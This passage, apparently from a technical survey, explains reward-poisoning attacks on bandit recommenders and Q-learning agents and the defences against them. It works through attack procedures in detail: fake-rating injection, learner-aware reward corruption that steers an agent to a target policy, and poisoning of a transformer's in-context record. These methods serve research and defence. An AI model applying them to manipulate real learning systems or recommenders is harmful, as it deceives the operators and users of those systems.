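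They also attacked UCB (upper confidence bound), which explores without randomness. It picks the arm with the highest value of

average + 3σ √(ln t / n),

where n is how often it has tried that arm. The second term is a bonus for arms it has tried less. The attacker now keeps A's average below B's by 2β plus an extra margin Δ₀. The recommender will show A again only if A's bonus exceeds Δ₀, which requires n < 9σ² ln t / Δ₀². Adding two for the start of the process, Jun and colleagues get an upper limit on how often the recommender shows A. With σ = 0.1 and Δ₀ = 0.1, the limit is 126 times in a million rounds, at a total cost of at most 87.

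Here, a larger margin lets the attacker reduce rewards by less in total. With Δ₀ = 0.3, the recommender shows A at most 15 times and the total reduction is at most 18, because a few large reductions at the start keep the recommender from showing A again for a long time. An attacker who knows T in advance can choose the margin so that the total reduction grows only as √log T. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) describes an attack with the same growth rate and includes a proof that no attack can do much better.

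### Fake ratings instead of altered ones

The attacker in these calculations can replace any visitor's rating with any number. In the ε-greedy example, if B's first rating is 0.5, the attacker has to change A's first rating to about −0.12. A system that accepts only ratings from 0 to 1 would reject that value.

In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can't change genuine ratings but can add fake ones within the permitted range, as someone with fake accounts could. The attacker waits until the recommender has shown A a certain number of times, then adds a batch of the lowest possible ratings. For example, if A has 100 ratings averaging 0.9, adding 125 ratings of 0 lowers the average to 0.4. With 225 ratings and σ = 0.1, A's UCB bonus is only 0.07 even in round 1,000,000, which gives A a score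 of 0.47. That is below B's average, so one batch stops the recommender from showing A for the rest of the million rounds.

This works because B's average is well above the lowest permitted rating. If everybody rated B close to 0, no batch of fake ratings could push A clearly below it. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) proved that in that case, an attacker who can add ratings only before a UCB recommender goes into service must also promote B. Genuine ratings gradually dilute the fake praise, so the attacker needs a lot of it. The attack that needs the fewest fake ratings uses about two thirds of them to praise B and the rest to lower A's average. For two films, a million rounds and σ = 0.1, the main term of the paper's formula gives about 20,000 fake ratings, which is only 2% of the number of rounds but far more than 125.

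### Learners that tolerate corruption

A recommender that showed each film 100 times before judging would have withstood an attack with a total budget of 25. That budget, spread over 100 ratings, lowers A's average by at most 0.25, to about 0.65, which is still above B's. The recommender loses 100 × 0.4 = 40 points during the longer trial. But it doesn't know the attacker's budget, and an attacker with 50 points would defeat it.

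Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, designed a learner that doesn't need to know the amount of corruption in advance. They define the corruption C as the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any arm's reward in that round. They start from a standard method that tries the arms in turn and drops any arm that looks clearly worse than another. False rewards in the first few rounds can make this method drop the best arm permanently.

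Their solution is to run several copies of this method, each acting less often than the one before. A copy that acts in one round in a thousand is exposed to only about a thousandth of the corruption, so its results are more reliable, though they take longer. When a slow copy drops an arm, all the faster copies drop it too.

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, found a simpler method that never drops an arm. It divides time into periods of increasing length and tries each arm less often the worse it looked in the previous period. Because it ignores earlier periods, an early false result soon stops affecting its choices. Its regret bound is the usual amount plus a term proportional to K × C, whereas Lykouris and colleagues' bound multiplies C by factors that grow when the arms are hard to tell apart. *A Near-optimal, Scalable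 and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) removes the K from that term.

No learner can avoid a loss proportional to C. If one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, an attacker can make them look identical for C rounds. The learner can only guess during that time, so it loses C/2 on average.

These guarantees don't apply to the attacker in the worked example, against whom a regret of around 25 or 50 would be a good result. Lykouris and colleagues assume that the attacker sets the false rewards before the learner makes its random choice of arm. Such an attacker would have to lower A's rating in all million rounds, for a total of 400,000, to be sure that A looked bad whenever the recommender showed it. Jun and colleagues' attacker sees the choice first, so randomness doesn't help the learner. Click fraud, one of Lykouris and colleagues' own examples,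 may be closer to Jun and colleagues' setting, since a bot can see which advertisement it has been given before it decides not to click.

In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) worked out what a learner can achieve against an attacker who acts after the learner has chosen an arm. In the table, S is the sum of 1/gap over the worse arms, and the formulas leave out constants and minor factors.

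| Learner | Attacker moves | Learner knows C | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | first | no | (KC + log T) · S · log T |
| Gupta and colleagues | first | no | KC + S · log² T |
| Wang and colleagues | second | yes | KC + S · log T |
| Wang and colleagues | second | no | KC² + √(KT) |

As the last row shows, a learner that doesn't know the attacker's budget may have to accept regret of order √(KT) even if nobody attacks it. With two films and a million rounds, √(KT) is about 1,400. Wang and colleagues show that learners can't avoid this problem altogether. If a learner has regret R when there is no attack, an attacker with a budget proportional to R can make it lose a constant amount in every round, as in the worked example, where the regret and the attacker's cost were both 25.

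### Training a learner on corrupted rewards

These guarantees hold for any set of arms. A learner with prior information about the kinds of task it will face might do better, and *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* tests this with a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models.

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) is trained on many bandit tasks to predict the best arm from a record of past choices and rewards. Its weights then stay fixed, but it still learns about each new task by reading its own growing record. An attacker can therefore poison its learning after training by changing the rewards in that record.

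The new version, AT-DPT, gets extra training under attack. In each of 200 tasks, a separate attacker learns to reduce the agent's true reward, while the agent learns to identify the best arm despite the altered rewards. Each task has five arms with true means between 0 and 1, noise of 0.3 and 500 steps. The attacker alters a random 40% of the rewards by adding a fixed offset for each arm. A penalty discourages offsets whose combined size (the square root of the sum of their squares) exceeds 3. A combined size of 3 is enough to lower the altered rewards by 3 on one arm or by about 1.3 on all five.

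The researchers also trained a learner-aware attacker, itself a transformer, which reads the agent's past choices and their true rewards before choosing each false reward. For comparison, they tested UCB, Thompson sampling (which draws a plausible value for each arm and picks the arm with the highest), and versions of both that other researchers had designed to resist corruption. The table gives regret over 500 steps. Choosing arms at random would produce a regret of about 167. Both trained attackers learned their attacks against AT-DPT.

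| Learner | No attack | Random offsets | Trained offsets | Learner-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT, trained against offsets | 13.8 | 39.7 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| AT-DPT, trained against learner-aware attacks | 21.3 | 41.4 | 38.0 | 37.1 |
| DPT | 12.1 | 37.3 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| Thompson sampling | 9.1 | 34.1 | 106.3 | 90.2 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.5 | 34.5 | 104.5 | 90.5 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.2 | 101.3 | 94.3 |
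| Robust UCB | 15.8 | 32.0 | 88.4 | 85.1 |

AT-DPT does far better than the others against the type of attack it trained on. When trained against offsets, it had no clear advantage against the learner-aware attacker, with a regret of 88.1, give or take about 20. Training against the learner-aware attacker lowered that regret to 37.1 but raised regret under trained offsets from 22.8 to 38.0. The researchers call that difference "quite small", although it is an increase of two thirds. Random offsets hurt both versions of AT-DPT more than trained ones did, so the trained attackers had not found the most damaging offsets.

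The corruption-resistant algorithms did poorly partly because the attack was so large. The total corruption, C, was about 120, and a guarantee that regret grows in proportion to C is weak when choosing at random would give a regret of only 167. Robust Thompson sampling has a setting for the expected amount of corruption, and with the recommended value of 120 it did worse than ordinary Thompson sampling. The researchers used 0.5 instead for the results in the table.

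Robust UCB discards the highest and lowest 40% of each arm's rewards. If the attacker has pushed 40% of a good arm's rewards far down, this removes the false rewards but also the top two thirds of the genuine ones, so the arm's estimate is about 0.33 too low. The attacker can raise a bad arm's estimate by the same amount by pushing its rewards up. Together, the two errors are enough to reverse most of the gaps between arms.

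Unlike the classical algorithms, AT-DPT trained on tasks of the same kind as the test tasks, so it could learn that an average reward of −2 must be false. It also had to be told the best arm during training. In a separate set of runs, replacing 30% of these answers with the second-best arm raised its regret under attack from 24.2 to 41.2. The attackers it faced in testing had trained alongside other copies of AT-DPT. A new attacker trained against the finished agent might do more damage, as happened with the Go programs.

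The advantage was smaller in a task with states, finding the better of two goals on a five-by-five grid. AT-DPT earned a reward of 242 per episode against attackers trained on AT-DPT, compared with 216 for DPT and 237 for natural policy gradient, a standard learning method that had trained on each grid for 100 episodes. With no attack, AT-DPT earned 267 and DPT earned 307.

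## Steering a Q-learning agent by changing its rewards

To steer a bandit algorithm, an attacker only has to make one option look worse than another. Steering a Q-learning agent is harder because the agent learns about many states, and a false reward in one state also changes its estimates in others. If the attacker wants to influence what the agent learns about a state it rarely visits, the attacker first has to get the agent to go there.

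In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) worked out how large the false rewards must be and how long such an attack takes. "Adaptive" means that the attacker takes into account how the agent is learning.

### A false reward in the learning rule

A Q-learning agent keeps a table with one estimated Q-value for each action in each state. Suppose it takes action a in state s, earns the reward r and arrives in state s′. The attacker adds δ to the reward on its way to the agent, which then updates one entry of the table:

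Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + δ + γ · max Q(s′, ·)).

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. The last term is the discounted value of the action that looks best in the new state. It passes estimates back from each state to the one before, which is how a false reward spreads through the table.

The agent explores by the ε-greedy rule. The attacker is white-box and sees the agent's table at every step. Each change δ to the reward must lie between −Δ and Δ. The attacker picks a target policy, which may leave some states open, and tries to minimise the expected number of steps at which the agent's table does not favour that policy. Zhang and colleagues call the attack feasible if this number stays finite over an endless run. The measure counts only these steps, so altering every reward by the full Δ carries no extra penalty, whereas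 the bandit attack aimed to keep the total change small.

Their running example is a chain of five squares with the goal at the right-hand end. The agent starts next to the goal and can move left or right. Every move costs 0.1 and reaching the goal earns 1, so the last move earns 0.9 overall. With γ = 0.9, working backwards from the goal gives these Q-values:

| Square | Move right | Move left |
|---|---|---|
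| 1 (left end) | 0.385 | 0.247 |
| 2 | 0.539 | 0.247 |
| 3 | 0.710 | 0.385 |
| 4 (start) | 0.900 | 0.539 |

Moving right is best everywhere. The attacker wants the agent to keep moving right in squares 2, 3 and 4, but to move left in square 1, which makes it hit a wall and stay in that square.

### How far false rewards can move the table

Zhang and colleagues proved that an attacker who can change each reward by at most Δ can't, in the long run, move any Q-value more than Δ/(1 − γ) from its true value Q*.

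The proof compares the victim with two imaginary agents that visit the same states and take the same actions. A "lucky" agent always receives the true reward plus Δ, and an "unlucky" one always receives the true reward minus Δ. All three start with the same table, so at first no entry in the victim's table is higher than the lucky agent's entry for the same state and action. No update can change this, because r + δ is at most r + Δ, the victim's best entry for the next state is no higher than the lucky agent's, and the weights α and 1 − α are never negative. By the same reasoning, the victim's entries never fall below the unlucky agent's.

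The two imaginary agents are simply learning ordinary tasks in which every reward is shifted by a constant. Standard theory guarantees that they converge to the right values for those tasks, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that α shrinks at a suitable rate (its values must add up to infinity, but their squares must not). A bonus of Δ on every step is worth

Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ).

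The victim's entries therefore end up within Δ/(1 − γ) of Q*, apart from an error that shrinks to zero.

To reverse the agent's preference in a state, the attacker has to close the gap in value between the best action and the action it wants the agent to take. Under this bound, it can raise the value of the action it wants by at most Δ/(1 − γ) and lower the value of the best action by at most the same amount. The attack must therefore fail if 2Δ/(1 − γ) is smaller than the gap.

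- Δ₁ = (1 − γ)/2 × the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions in any state. Below Δ₁, the agent eventually learns its best policy despite the attack.
- Δ₂ = (1 − γ)/2 × the largest gap that the target policy requires the attacker to close. Below Δ₂, the attacker can't keep the whole target policy in place, though it may still stop the agent from settling on the best one.

In the chain, the smallest gap is in square 1, the only square where the attacker wants a change. That gap is 0.385 − 0.247, or 0.1385 using unrounded values, so both thresholds are 0.1 × 0.1385 / 2 = 0.0069.

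For a given gap, a more patient agent is easier to attack. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 would make the threshold ten times lower. Zhang and colleagues suggest that designers choose rewards that leave large gaps between good and bad actions. The guarantee covers only the agent's eventual policy, so an attacker below the threshold could still cause many mistakes early on. It is also stricter than necessary for the chain, because it allows for false rewards that add up forever, while the route from the left end to the goal is only four moves long.

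### An attack with fixed false rewards

The simplest attack gives each action in each state a fixed false reward, regardless of what the agent has learned so far. The attacker chooses the Q-table it wants the agent to learn, then works out rewards that would produce it.

1. Take the true Q-values. In each state where the attacker has a preference, raise the target action by Δ/(1 + γ) and lower the others by the same amount. Call the new table Q′.
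2. For each state and action, calculate the reward R′(s, a) = Q′(s, a) − γ × (the expected value of the best entry of Q′ in the next state).
3. Whenever the agent takes a in s, add the difference between R′ and the true reward.

A learner that receives R′ is solving an ordinary task for which Q′ is the right answer, so Q-learning converges to Q′. The changes stay within the limit, because each reward shifts by at most Δ/(1 + γ) for the entry itself plus γΔ/(1 + γ) for the next state, and these add up to Δ. The target action comes out ahead if 2Δ/(1 + γ) exceeds the gap, so the attack is sure to work above

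Δ₃ = (1 + γ)/2 × the largest gap to close.

On the chain, this is 0.95 × 0.1385 = 0.132. With Δ = 0.2, for example, the attacker changes the reward for hitting the wall from −0.1 to 0.035, and the reward for moving right in square 1 from −0.1 to −0.3. In square 1, the agent then learns to value hitting the wall at 0.352 and moving right at 0.280.

Radanović and colleagues point out that this type of attack works on any reasonable learner, because the attacker never needs to see the agent's table. However, the false rewards in square 1 have no effect until the agent goes there.

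### Leading the agent to the states that matter

The learner-aware attack solves this by luring the agent to each target state. It combines a way to make a single correction with a route to those states.

To make a correction, the attacker calculates the entry Q̃ that the agent would store if it received the true reward. If the agent has just taken an action that the attacker wants, and Q̃ would not put that action ahead of its best rival, the attacker adds

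δ = (rival's entry − Q̃ + η) / α,

where η is a small margin. It divides by α because the update takes in only that fraction of the reward. If the agent has taken an unwanted action, the attacker subtracts just enough to put it behind the best wanted one. With two actions, one visit to a state is enough to set the agent's preference there, as long as the required change is within the limit.

To plan the route, the attacker ranks the target states by their distance from the start and works on the farthest first. While working on one state, it uses corrections in other states to send the agent to that state by the quickest path, except in states it has already finished, where it preserves the target action. On the chain, the attack proceeds as follows.

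1. The agent starts in square 4. The attacker makes moving left look best in squares 4, 3 and 2, and the agent walks away from the goal to square 1.
2. In square 1, the attacker makes hitting the wall look best.
3. The agent stays at the wall until a random move or a new episode takes it elsewhere. The attacker then makes moving right look best in square 2, without disturbing the preference in square 1.
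4. It does the same in square 3 and finally in square 4.

The order matters because, if the attacker had begun with square 2, the agent would have turned back there each time and could have reached square 1 only by a random move. After the last step, the attacker keeps watching and makes a correction whenever an update would upset the target policy.

Some of these corrections are large. Suppose the table is still blank, α is 0.9 and the agent moves right from square 4 into the goal. The true reward of 0.9 would set that entry to 0.81. The attacker has to keep it below the entry for moving left, which is 0, and so must subtract slightly more than 0.9 from the reward. Reaching the goal then seems to earn nothing. This fits the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, in which the attack on the chain needs a limit of about 1 for every correction to go through in full. They call this threshold Δ₄.

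| Limit on each change | Result | Value on the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Below Δ₁ | The agent eventually learns its best policy | 0.0069 |
| Below Δ₂ | The attacker can't hold the target policy | 0.0069 |
| Above Δ₃ | The fixed attack succeeds | 0.132 |
| Above Δ₄ | The learner-aware attack succeeds | 1 |

Between Δ₂ and Δ₃, these theorems don't determine whether an attack can succeed. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) gives an exact test for this in one class of environments.

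### Exponential and polynomial time

Under the fixed attack, the agent soon learns to head for the goal from square 4, which the target policy also requires. After that, it moves left only when it explores at random. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the chance of moving left is 5% at each step.

The agent takes 20 steps on average to get from square 4 to square 3. From there, it is 19 times as likely to go back as to go on, so reaching square 2 takes another 400 steps and reaching square 1 takes 7,620 more, for a total of 8,040. Adding one square to the chain would raise the total to about 153,000, and it grows exponentially from there, by a factor of roughly 19 per square. An agent that the attacker steers left needs only three moves plus the occasional repeat.

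Zhang and colleagues proved that the learner-aware attack spends at most

k|S||A|H/(1 − ε) + |A|/(1 − ε) · (|A|/ε)^k · D

steps off target. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, k is the number of target states, H is the maximum length of an episode, and D is the expected travel time between the two states that are farthest apart, when the agent takes the quickest route but still explores. In a grid, D grows no faster than |S|², so the whole expression is polynomial if episodes are not too long and k grows no faster than the logarithm of |S|. The limit Δ must also be large enough that the attacker never has to cut a correction short.

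The attacker needs few target states because each one can become an obstacle once the attacker has dealt with it. If the action taught there leads the wrong way, the agent can get past only by a random move, which can multiply the travel time by up to |A|/ε. The proven bound includes this delay at every target state, whatever order the attacker uses. It is therefore very loose for the chain, where all four squares are target states and the bound exceeds a million steps. Dealing with the farthest square first avoids most of these obstacles, and in tests the time grew only linearly with the length of the chain.

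Zhang and colleagues did not prove that every fixed attack takes exponential time, although their abstract describes fixed attacks as requiring it. Their theorem gives an exponential upper bound on the time that one particular fixed attack takes. They support the broader claim with the chain calculation and a search for better fixed attacks, which did not find a fast one.

### Comparing the attacks at the same limit

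In 1,000 runs of up to 100,000 steps on the chain, the agent spent an average of 9,430 steps off target under the fixed attack with Δ = 0.2 and 30.4 under the learner-aware attack with Δ = 1. The learner-aware attacker could also make changes five times as large, so the roughly 300-fold difference cannot be attributed to watching the learner alone.

For a fairer comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained attackers with TD3, a standard deep reinforcement learning method for continuous actions. This treats the attack as a Markov decision process, as McMahan and colleagues did for a victim with a fixed policy, except that the attacker's state includes the victim's whole Q-table. One attacker saw only the current state, action and next state. Another also saw the Q-table and started from the hand-designed learner-aware attack. They tested both on the chain with limits of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.

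At Δ = 1, the learner-aware attacker got the agent onto the target policy in only 13 steps, while the attacker that couldn't see the table still had a large cost and had gained little from the higher limit. At Δ = 0.1, the learner-aware attacker did no better than the other, probably because reaching the goal still seems to earn at least 0.8 when the attacker can subtract only 0.1, so it can't easily make the agent turn round.

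In another test, Zhang and colleagues gave every attacker the same limit, Δ = 2, and varied the chain's length from 3 to 12 states. The best fixed attack's cost grew roughly exponentially with length, while both learner-aware attacks' costs grew linearly.

These experiments test the attacks but not the theorems, because the agent used a constant learning rate of 0.9 and the theorems require a shrinking one. Every attack succeeded even at Δ = 0.1, below the threshold of 0.132. The chain also favours the learner-aware attacker, because the target policy concerns a square that the agent would otherwise almost never visit. An attacker has less need to guide the agent when the target policy concerns squares it already visits often.

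In four tasks, including two on a ten-by-ten grid, TD3 attackers trained from scratch never taught the agent all the target actions, only those in states it often visited. Attackers that started from the hand-designed attack sometimes improved on it considerably. In one grid task, the hand-designed order was inefficient because the farthest target state lay in the middle of a path through the others. The hand-designed attack took about 1,000 steps, and the improved version took about 500.

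Zhang and colleagues also attacked a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network, after it had learned to balance the pole in CartPole. They let only the network's last layer keep learning, to keep the attacker's problem manageable. A trained attacker ruined the network's performance much faster than one that subtracted 1.1 from every reward.

### Attackers who know less

The learner-aware attack requires access to the agent's Q-table at every step, which an outsider would rarely have. Radanović and colleagues add that the false rewards for the same action change over time, which may make them easier to detect. An attacker who doesn't know the environment can first give the agent random rewards so that it explores widely, then learn about the environment by watching the agent.

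An attacker who only wants to cause damage needs much less information, as Majadas, García and Fernández showed in *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (2021).

Majadas and colleagues tested an attacker on 20-by-20 grids that knew nothing about the learner and could only flip the sign of the reward for reaching a goal. Flipping it with probability p shrinks the average reward for a goal to 1 − 2p times its true value. At p = 0.3, agents that rarely explored partly recovered but never regained their original performance. Above p = 0.4, every agent lost its policy. Attacking in every episode required the fewest false rewards overall, because occasional true rewards let the agent repair its estimates.

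A learner-aware attack can be almost as simple. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a paper on controlling wireless networks, the attacker waits until the agent's estimated value passes a threshold, then flips the sign of the reward or scales it down.

### Learners that expect some false rewards

Zhang and colleagues limit the size of each change but not how often the attacker makes one. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, instead limit the share of rewards the attacker can corrupt and allow false rewards of any size. They proved that ordinary Q-learning can then have arbitrarily large errors, even when that share is small. Their remedy estimates each reward from its past values with methods that resist outliers, which leaves an error that grows with the corrupted share.

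*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) extends this approach to an agent that learns from a single stream of experience. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) gives the first guarantee for Q-learning when the attacker falsifies the observed states as well as the rewards. In the 2025 model, every reward has the same probability of being false. Zhang and colleagues' attacker does not fit this model, because it chooses which rewards to change and concentrates on the start of learning.

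### Working backwards from a minimal attack

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, instead exploit the attacker's wish to change the rewards as little as possible. Their learner receives a complete list of rewards, one for each action in each state, and knows that someone may have altered it. The attacker makes its target policy better than every other policy by at least a margin ε†, using the smallest total change that achieves this (measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes).

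A simplified version of their one-state example has three options with true rewards of 10, 9 and 3. The attacker wants the agent to pick the third option, and wants that option's reward to appear at least 1 higher than the others. The smallest change that achieves this turns the rewards into 7, 7 and 8. An agent that learns from these altered rewards picks the third option and earns its true reward of 3.

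The defended agent asks which true rewards could have led to this list. An attacker who makes a minimal change lowers a rival only as far as the margin requires, and raises the target by the total amount it takes from the rivals. The true rewards must therefore have been

7 + x, 7 + y and 8 − x − y,

for some x and y that are not negative. Suppose the agent picks the options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Its true expected reward is

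7p₁ + 7p₂ + 8p₃ + x(p₁ − p₃) + y(p₂ − p₃).

If p₃ is larger than p₁ or p₂, a large enough x or y makes this arbitrarily bad. To be safe, the agent must give the suspicious option no more probability than either of the others. The best choice that satisfies this is to pick each option a third of the time, for an expected reward of 7.33. In this example, the agent actually earns 7.33, compared with 3 without the defence and 10 with the true rewards.

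With several states, the agent applies the same reasoning to whole policies. It looks for policies that differ from the target policy in one action and score worse by exactly the margin, since the attacker may have lowered their scores. It then finds the policy with the best worst-case score using linear programming, a standard method that runs in polynomial time. Banihashem and colleagues proved that this policy scores at least as well under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. The agent can calculate the policy's score under the poisoned rewards, which gives it a minimum for the true score. On a four-state chain, the best policy scored 0.34, the attacker's target −0.42 and the defended policy 0.03.

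The guarantee doesn't ensure that the agent will do nearly as well as the best policy. When actions don't affect which state comes next, Banihashem and colleagues also give an upper limit on the loss relative to that policy. The limit is roughly half of what an undefended agent would lose, plus some smaller terms. In the three-option example, the limit is 3.67, the defended agent loses 2.67 and an undefended agent loses 7. In some other environments, the defended agent can lose more than the undefended one.

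The defence requires the agent to know the transition probabilities, how the attacker measures the size of a change, and an upper limit on the margin. Either overestimating or underestimating the margin can be harmful.

- If the agent in the example allows for margins of up to 2 and the attacker uses slightly more, the agent concludes that the rewards are genuine and picks the option worth 3. This evasion makes the attacker's total change only about 13% larger.
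- If nobody has tampered with the rewards and they really are 7, 7 and 8, the defended agent earns 7.33 instead of 8.

The journal version, by Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023), shows that the agent's guarantee depends on how the attacker measures the size of its changes. If the attacker minimises the largest single change, no policy has a guaranteed minimum in some environments. If the agent knows only that the measure belongs to a broad family that excludes this one, a guarantee exists, but finding the best defence is NP-hard.

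The defence doesn't cover the learner-aware attack, which has no fixed list of rewards to work back from. It also assumes that the agent visits every state whichever policy it follows. This assumption fails in the five-square chain, where an agent that follows the target policy without exploring never visits square 1.

*Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) covers a defence-aware attacker, who changes the margin from round to round after observing the defence. The defender treats each possible setting of the margin as an arm of a bandit and learns which works best. Over T rounds, its shortfall from the best fixed setting grows only as √T, ignoring minor factors. In a nine-state navigation task, the defender had to choose among 20 settings. An agent that ignored the poisoned rewards and learned from past scores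 alone had to choose among 512 policies and took far longer to improve.

Nika and colleagues also proved that a defender who doesn't know which of two methods the attacker is using can fall behind by a constant amount in every round. The defender that does succeed relies on learning its policy's true score after each round, feedback that the attacker can't falsify.

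## Which environments resist reward poisoning

Some environments resist certain attacks even without a defence, because the agent's evidence about one action is also evidence about another. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues call this intrinsic robustness and give a test for it.

### Linear environments and cheap attacks

A Q-learning agent with a table learns a separate value for each action in each state. Most real tasks have too many states for that, so agents describe each state-action pair by a list of d numbers, called features, and generalise from them. In a linear Markov decision process, the expected reward and the probability of each next state are both linear functions of the features φ(s, a).

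- The reward at step h is a weighted sum of the features, φ(s, a) · θₕ. The weights θₕ are the same for every state and action.
- The probabilities of the next state are a mixture of d fixed distributions, and the features give the proportions.

Q-values are then weighted sums of the features too, so the agent needs to learn only d weights for each step. The features can be complicated functions of the situation, such as the output of a neural network. A table is the special case in which every state-action pair has its own feature.

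The agent plays T episodes of H steps each, and a white-box attacker may replace any reward. The attack's total change is the sum of the sizes of its changes to the rewards. The environment is attackable for a given target policy if, for any no-regret learner, there is an attack under which the share of episodes where the learner departs from the target policy and the average change per episode both go to zero as T grows. A total change of √T, for example, is small enough for the average to go to zero, since it comes to 1,000 over a million episodes, or 0.001 per episode.

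### The test

The attacker looks for false weights θ† that make the gap ε as large as possible under three constraints.

1. In every state that the target policy visits, the target action's Q-value under the false weights is at least ε higher than any other action's.
2. In those states, the false weights give the target action its true reward.
3. The length of each step's weight vector (the square root of the sum of its squares) is at most √d.

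The first constraint makes the target policy look best. The second keeps the total change to the rewards small, which is also why the attacker in the film example left film B's ratings alone. The third keeps the false rewards bounded. If we replace this third constraint with a limit on each change and give every state-action pair its own feature, the test recovers Zhang and colleagues' threshold Δ₃.

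This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that the environment is attackable if the largest possible gap, ε*, is positive. The attacker leaves the target actions' rewards alone and uses the false weights to set the reward for any other action. This looks to the agent like an ordinary environment in which the target policy is best. Each episode in which the agent departs from that policy adds at least ε* to its regret, so the number of such episodes is at most its regret divided by ε*. With a regret of 2,000 after a million episodes and ε* = 0.1, the agent departs in at most 20,000 episodes, or 2%, and the attacker changes no rewards in the rest.

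If ε* is negative, at least one no-regret learner resists reward poisoning. The proof uses LSVI-UCB, which fits its weights by least squares and adds a bonus for combinations of features that have rarely occurred. If an attack that corrupted the rewards only a little made this learner follow the target policy almost always, nearly all its evidence about the target actions would be genuine, so its estimates for them would approach the true values. Because the learner keeps choosing those actions, its weights must also give them values at least as high as those of the alternatives. Weights with both properties would satisfy the program with a gap of zero or more, which contradicts a negative ε*.

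The argument is less complete when ε* is exactly zero, because it considers only attacks of the form the program describes. To satisfy the third constraint, the proof also replaces standard LSVI-UCB with a version whose penalty on large weights increases over time. This version is still no-regret, but other no-regret learners in the same environment might be easier to steer.

### Full loads and half loads

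A one-step example shows how shared features can stop an attack. Suppose a robot chooses on each trip between a full load of cans, with a true reward of 0.8, and a half load, with a true reward of 0.4. The attacker wants the robot to carry half loads.

Suppose the robot's only feature is the size of the load, which is either 1 or 0.5. It then learns a single weight, whose true value is 0.8. The second constraint requires 0.5 × θ† = 0.4, so θ† must also be 0.8. A full load therefore still looks worth 0.8, and ε* = 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4.

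We can also calculate how much an attacker must change the rewards to make the robot prefer half loads. The robot prefers full loads as long as the weight it estimates is positive. With least squares, this estimate has the same sign as the sum, over all trips, of load size times reward. Genuine rewards add 0.8 to this sum for each full load and 0.2 for each half load, and changing a reward by 1 shifts the sum by at most 1. After a million trips, genuine rewards have added at least 200,000 to the sum, so the attacker must have changed the rewards by at least that much in total.

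If each load instead has its own feature, (1, 0) for full and (0, 1) for half, the true weights are 0.8 and 0.4. The second constraint fixes only the half load's weight, so the attacker can set the full load's weight to 0, for a gap of 0.4. The attacker reports a reward of 0 whenever the robot carries a full load, and a no-regret learner soon stops carrying full loads.

The cans and the true rewards are the same in both versions. The first robot resists poisoning because it assumes that reward is proportional to load, so it also couldn't learn the truth if full loads really were worthless.

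An attack can fail even when every action has its own feature. Suppose false rewards must stay between 0 and 1, and an unwanted first move leads to a state where the target action earns 0.9. If the target policy visits that state in other episodes, the attacker must leave that reward unchanged. Even if the attacker reduces the first move's own reward to 0, an agent that makes the move can still earn 0.9 in total, so the attack fails if the target policy's own route earns less than 0.9.

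Intrinsic robustness applies to one target policy at a time. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the program to an attacker who would accept any of several actions in each state. This attacker may succeed even when the exact target policy can't be achieved. They also describe an attack for someone who doesn't know the environment's weights or transitions. It first steers the agent while gathering data, then uses the data to calculate penalties. Under some further assumptions, the amount of tampering grows no faster than about T^(3/4), where T is the number of episodes, so 100 times as many episodes would require up to about 32 times as much tampering. If this attack can't find suitable penalties, other attacks may still work.

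### Tests on learned features

Few realistic tasks are exactly linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to produce features that make a task approximately linear. Its results vary from run to run. By stopping some runs early and adjusting the settings, they collected 100 sets of features that the test classified as vulnerable and 100 that it classified as robust for each of four tasks. They then ran attacks lasting up to 20,000 episodes on agents that used these features.

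| Task | Attacker's goal | Goal achieved when predicted vulnerable | Goal not achieved when predicted robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Never reach the goal square | 98% | 93% |
| HalfCheetah | Run backwards | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | Head for the wrong hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold the rod at 90 degrees | 97% | 93% |

The total amount by which the attacker changed the rewards also followed the predictions. Its growth slowed over time in every case predicted to be vulnerable, and did not slow in 92% to 100% of those predicted to be robust.

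These are good predictions about the sets of features, but they don't show that any of the four tasks is robust. HalfCheetah appears under both headings, although the simulated robot was the same each time. As with the two loads, another agent could describe the same task with different features and be open to attack. The theorem also requires rewards and transitions to be exactly linear in the features, and learned features only approximate this. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues accept that there may be no guarantee for the original task, but in their conclusion they call intrinsic robustness "a strong safeguard" in applied systems. Features from a run that stopped early may also describe the task badly, so an agent might fail to learn the attacker's goal for reasons unrelated to the attack.

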